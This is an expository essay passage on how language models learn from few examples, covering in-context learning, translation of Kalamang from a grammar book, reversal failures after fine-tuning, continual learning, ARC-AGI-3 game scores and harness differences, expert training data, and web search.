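Several rules fit the first case, such as adding 3 to the sum of the two numbers, subtracting 4 from their product, or adding the second number to twice the first. For the second case these rules give 9, 4 and 8. The correct answer is 8, so only the third rule fits both cases, and it gives 13 for the question. A third solved case would make it less likely that the rule had fitted by luck. A good language model can answer 13 straight away, even though it was never trained on tamo.

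The model's parameters stay the same throughout. Its calculation for each token uses the tokens before it, so the solved cases affect its answer just as the start of a sentence affects its prediction of the end. Researchers have found a simple circuit in trained networks that locates an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next there. Pretraining produces such circuits because names and formats often recur within a document.

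Two examples were enough (n was small) because the model already knew arithmetic (the prior P was large). If tamo had been a table of random answers, the first two would not have helped the model predict the third. Pretraining therefore lets a model learn new combinations of familiar things from few examples, but it doesn't do this for arbitrary facts. Learning a new language involves both, since its grammar follows rules but most of its words are arbitrary.

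### A language from one book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to translate between Kalamang and English from reference materials in its input. *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper that uses the same test, lists these materials as a grammar book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. Tanzer's team scored the results with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. The best model scored about 45 in each direction, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 52 into English and 57 into Kalamang.

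This looked like learning a language by reading a description of it. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of the book were responsible by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the example sentences and word pairs separately from the explanations of grammar. Its scores use chrF++, which also accounts for word order.

| Material in the input | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
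|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with glosses | 23,000 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

A gloss labels each part of a sentence with its meaning and grammatical role, such as an ending that marks a noun as the object. Aycock and colleagues conclude that nearly all the improvement comes from the examples and that the model can't make good use of the explanations when it translates. For translation into Kalamang, a selection of example sentences totaling only 800 words scored 38.9, higher than the whole book.

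Their conclusion is convincing for translation into English, where the examples did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, examples without glosses scored 3.6 points below the book, while examples with glosses scored only 0.7 below it. Glosses are condensed grammatical analysis, so grammar does seem to help when it is attached to the sentence it explains. The test is also small, with 100 sentences in all, and Aycock and colleagues point out that the person in the original study may have learned from the test sentences while translating them.

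*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) uses invented formal languages to isolate a model's ability to follow written rules. The model receives a complete grammar linking two of these languages and a sentence to translate. Accuracy falls markedly as the grammar gets bigger and the sentences get longer. Common errors are choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, making up words and leaving words untranslated. A model can therefore fail to apply all the rules it needs even when they are all in its input.

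Training can improve a model's ability to translate an unfamiliar language using reference material supplied with the text. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages for each sentence it had to translate. They trained one version by ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations and another by reinforcement learning, with the chrF score of each attempt as its reward. They then tested both on languages that neither had trained on.

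| Version | Romansh varieties used in training | Kalamang | Average of five new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34 | 26 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned | 60 | 29 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 35 | 27 |

Fine-tuning gave the best results on the languages it covered but made the model worse at most new ones. The reinforcement-learning version had apparently learned more about using a dictionary and examples, which helps with any language, but its translations were still poor. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review, describes chrF++ scores between 25 and 55 as almost usable for translation from rare languages into English.

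*Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) says that even the best models can't translate Kalamang unaided, but its evidence is the original test, which used models from 2023. The grammar book and dictionary have been online for years, so newer models may have learned some Kalamang in pretraining.

### The same facts in the input and in the parameters

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) gave people and models the same new facts to learn. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess, such as Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley and Kennedy. The learners saw only true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders. Someone who has learned that Lincoln is better than Einstein should also know that Einstein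 is worse than Lincoln, and be able to work out from the statements about neighbours how Lincoln compares with Presley.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 70 billion parameters. They also tested the same models with the statements and correct answers in the input. With this input, the models passed 90 per cent accuracy within two repetitions. People took ten repetitions on average, and the fine-tuned models took 35.

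Unlike people, fine-tuned models eventually got every learned statement right, but they were no better than chance when the names came in the reverse order. Across the whole test, fine-tuned models scored 79 per cent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley and 73 per cent when it put Presley first, while people scored 90 and 86 per cent. Models given the statements in their input did better than fine-tuned models but worse than people, and they made more mistakes when the ranking was surprising.

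Of the 54 people included in the results, 29 said they had kept an explicit ranking in mind while learning, though nobody had told them to. Those who used a ranking during the test scored about ten points higher than the others and answered faster. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the ranking as a single line in its input, it got almost everything right. It could reason from a ranking it was given but hadn't made good use of one it had to build from separate statements.

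The comparison somewhat overstates how well people learn, because Han and McClelland excluded the quarter of participants who hadn't learned the statements well enough. The number of repetitions required for fine-tuning also depends on its settings. But neither point explains why a model that had learned all the statements failed when the names changed places.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar difference when they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from the work on the reversal curse. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, the model almost never picked the right name for a description. It did worse than random guessing because it preferred names that had come at the end of other training sentences. When the whole collection of sentences was in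 its input, it was nearly always right.

The order of a sentence matters less when the sentence is in the model's input, because the model can start from the description in the question and find the name beside it in the sentence. Fine-tuning on the sentence only teaches the model to go from the name to the description.

The same team also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense ones. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". A model that learns that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony. In-context learning was again better than fine-tuning at reversals and at inferences like this one, though by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, probably because other facts in the set supported the same answer. Both methods had trouble with categories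 for which the training text gave only one fact.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model write down conclusions it drew from the facts in its input, and fine-tuned on these as well as the original text. With this addition, fine-tuning did as well as in-context learning, and often better. The method supplies in advance the kind of conclusions that Han and McClelland's best participants drew for themselves.

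### After the session ends

In-context learning doesn't change a model's parameters, so a model that has just learned to translate some Kalamang from a book has to process the book again for the next user.

A program can save notes and put them back into the model's input later, as many assistants now do. This works well for a person's name or the state of a project. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and it may use long inputs badly. In their largest experiments, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the documents, partly because longer inputs made it more likely to confuse facts.

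*Cartridges* describes a more compact way to store a document. As a model reads, it calculates a large set of numbers for every token and uses them to process later tokens. The method trains a much smaller set of numbers to replace these for one document, using practice conversations that the model generates about it. The model's own parameters don't change, so a developer still has to choose and load the smaller set whenever someone asks about that document.

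Continual learning would go further by repeatedly adding new knowledge to the parameters without damaging what was already there. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured this damage by teaching a small model new facts and then testing it on older general knowledge. Its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 11 per cent when the team used a network with a large store of memory slots and changed just the few slots most specific to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways.

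*SIEVE* (2026) tries to train written instructions and knowledge into a model's parameters using little material. For Kalamang, it uses about 50,000 tokens of the grammar book and about 375 sentence pairs. It breaks the material into small units, such as a single rule, a group of word translations or an example sentence. This is closer to how a student uses a textbook than training on the raw pages is.

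Updating a model's parameters while people are using it causes problems besides forgetting. Millions of people share the same parameters, so a false claim learned from one user could affect everyone, and a private fact could leak to strangers. The developer would also have to repeat its safety tests as the model changed. For now, it is simpler to leave the parameters unchanged between releases and supply new information through the input.

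### Games without instructions

It is hard to test learning speed with facts or languages because a model's training data may have included something similar. In 2019 François Chollet introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that were meant to reduce this advantage. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

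*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how machines caught up. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which briefly trains a model on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. The 2025 winner scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released that year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25 per cent.

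ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects that keep existing, simple geometry, gravity and characters with goals.

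Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So its claim that people can solve all of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve each one.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a is the number the model needs to finish a level and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for the people who finished it, then

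level score = (h / a)²

If a person sets a baseline of 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15. A model that finished only the first two levels, using twice as many actions as the person, would get 25 per cent of 3/15, or 5 per cent for the game. Beating the baseline could raise its score on a level slightly above 100 per cent, but its total for a game can't exceed 100 per cent.

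| Reported | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | provider's | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | provider's | 100% |

The two September scores differ because of the harness, the program that shows the model the game and sends back its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible reply. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses old material when the record gets too long.

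The difference therefore lies mostly in memory within a game. The Decoder reported in July that the standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and compressed old material instead, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

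The 62.7 per cent score is the better measure of progress since March because every model was tested under nearly the same conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that many researchers object to the higher score because other developers can't use OpenAI's harness. The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, though, because people remember their reasoning from one key press to the next.

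Under those conditions Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

Astra therefore learns a new game from less experience than the typical person in the tests, but it needs a lot of computation. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid people around $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Measuring learning by experience also favours a player who thinks for a long time before each action. A person may press a key just to see what it does, because that is quicker than working it out.

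### Practice on similar games

Practice might explain some of Astra's success. A developer could have a model invent and solve thousands of puzzles, check the answers with a program and train on the correct solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3, it gave the model the puzzles as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

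ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make preparation harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones were made to work differently. ARC Prize also found that preparing for particular games can transfer badly to others. A harness that researchers had built with a few public games in mind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

Astra can't have memorised the private games if they stayed private. But it may have practised on many similar games, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its training to rule this out. Both models used the standard harness, so a difference in harness can't explain the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Better general reasoning could explain it, and so could more practice at exploring unfamiliar programs.

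A system designed for these games can score highly without the broad knowledge of a leading commercial model. ARC Prize (2026) describes the leading entry in the open competition in June, from a team called Tufa Labs, as a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem and writes Python code to work out the rules. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition in December with 72.56 per cent. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real work.

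### The price of each new profession

Office work is a less clear test. Patel bases his claim that trained models learn it slowly on the hundreds of experts whom developers pay for each skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, which supply developers with training data. The two companies recruit specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents, lawyers to write realistic reports on mergers, and consultants to produce market research. These experts also explain their reasoning and write marking schemes.

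Experts are needed partly because of how reinforcement learning works. In the method that Šnajdr and colleagues used, called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. A program scores each attempt and calculates its advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's score, μ is the group's average score and σ is the spread of those scores. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails with the same score, the model learns nothing from the task.

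Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a task on any attempt. In 1,000 attempts, its chance of succeeding even once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

If training on experts' examples raises a model's chance of solving a textbook problem to 1 in 100, the model will almost certainly succeed several times in 1,000 attempts, so it can then improve through practice. A student, by contrast, might need to work through the same problem only once or twice.

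The amount of data that developers buy doesn't show how little a model needs, because a company competing for customers has a reason to keep buying examples for as long as they improve its product. In smaller experiments, the amount needed varies by task. Gyung Hyun Je and Colin Raffel, in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 30 specialised tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields. The model improved almost at once on some tasks, with only 50 examples, but hardly improved on others until it had many more. Performance usually levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

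Those tasks mostly required a short answer that a program could mark. Writing a merger report involves many more decisions, and experts may disagree about which report is best, so Patel may well be right that learning to do it takes far more data. But his estimate of hundreds of experts per skill is based on the industry's hiring, and no controlled experiment has compared a model with human trainees on such work.

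Developers can tolerate the inefficiency because one training run serves every copy of the model. If it cost $50 million to teach a model to write some kind of report, and people used that skill 500 million times, the training would add ten cents to the cost of each use. A model can be worth training even if it has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, whereas a person who needed to read that much would never be, as Patel says.

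Paying hundreds of experts to prepare a model works only for tasks that many people need. Nobody will do it for a company's unusual accounting system that may have twenty users, or for a problem that came up this morning and may never come up again. The model then has to learn from a manual, a few examples or a colleague's explanation in its input, and how quickly it learns matters as much as it would for a new employee.

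### Looking things up on the web

Today's models come closest to learning quickly from the Internet when they search the web. Developers train a model to use a search engine. When someone asks about yesterday's election, the model writes a search query, and a program runs it and adds the results to the model's input. The model then chooses a page, and the program adds that page's text too. The model can answer from what it has read or search again with a better query. It can read dozens of pages in a few minutes.

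A model that looks something up on the web learns it in context, which avoids the main weaknesses of pretraining on rare facts. A single clear page can be enough, even if the model never learned the fact in training. The order in which a sentence states the fact matters little, and the information can be more recent than the model's training cutoff.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests this ability with 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. For example, the task might be to identify a research paper from where two of its authors studied and roughly when it appeared. People who tried the questions gave up on about 70 per cent of them after two hours. GPT-4o with ordinary web access answered 1.9 per cent correctly, while OpenAI's Deep Research, a system trained to search persistently, answered 51.5 per cent. In February 2026 Anthropic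 reported 84 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Models have therefore become very good at finding obscure facts online. The test is weaker evidence of whether they can judge conflicting sources, since each question has one accepted answer. Its questions have also been public since 2025, so some answers may now be on pages that a model can find.

Looking up a fact does not teach it to the model. If a thousand people ask the same question, the model may have to search a thousand times, and the last answer will be no better informed than the first. The model may also fail to search when it needs to. A pharmacist who knows that two drugs interact will notice when both appear on a prescription, but a model that has never learned about the interaction may not search for it.

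Search also works best when a few pages contain the answer. To understand a field, a person connects thousands of things learned over many years, including things that seemed unimportant at the time. A model can read only a small part of a field's literature in one session, and it relies on its parameters for the rest. Bostrom imagined a machine that gained a great deal of knowledge soon after its makers connected it to the Internet. A model with web access can look up much of that knowledge within minutes, but it keeps none of what it reads unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it.
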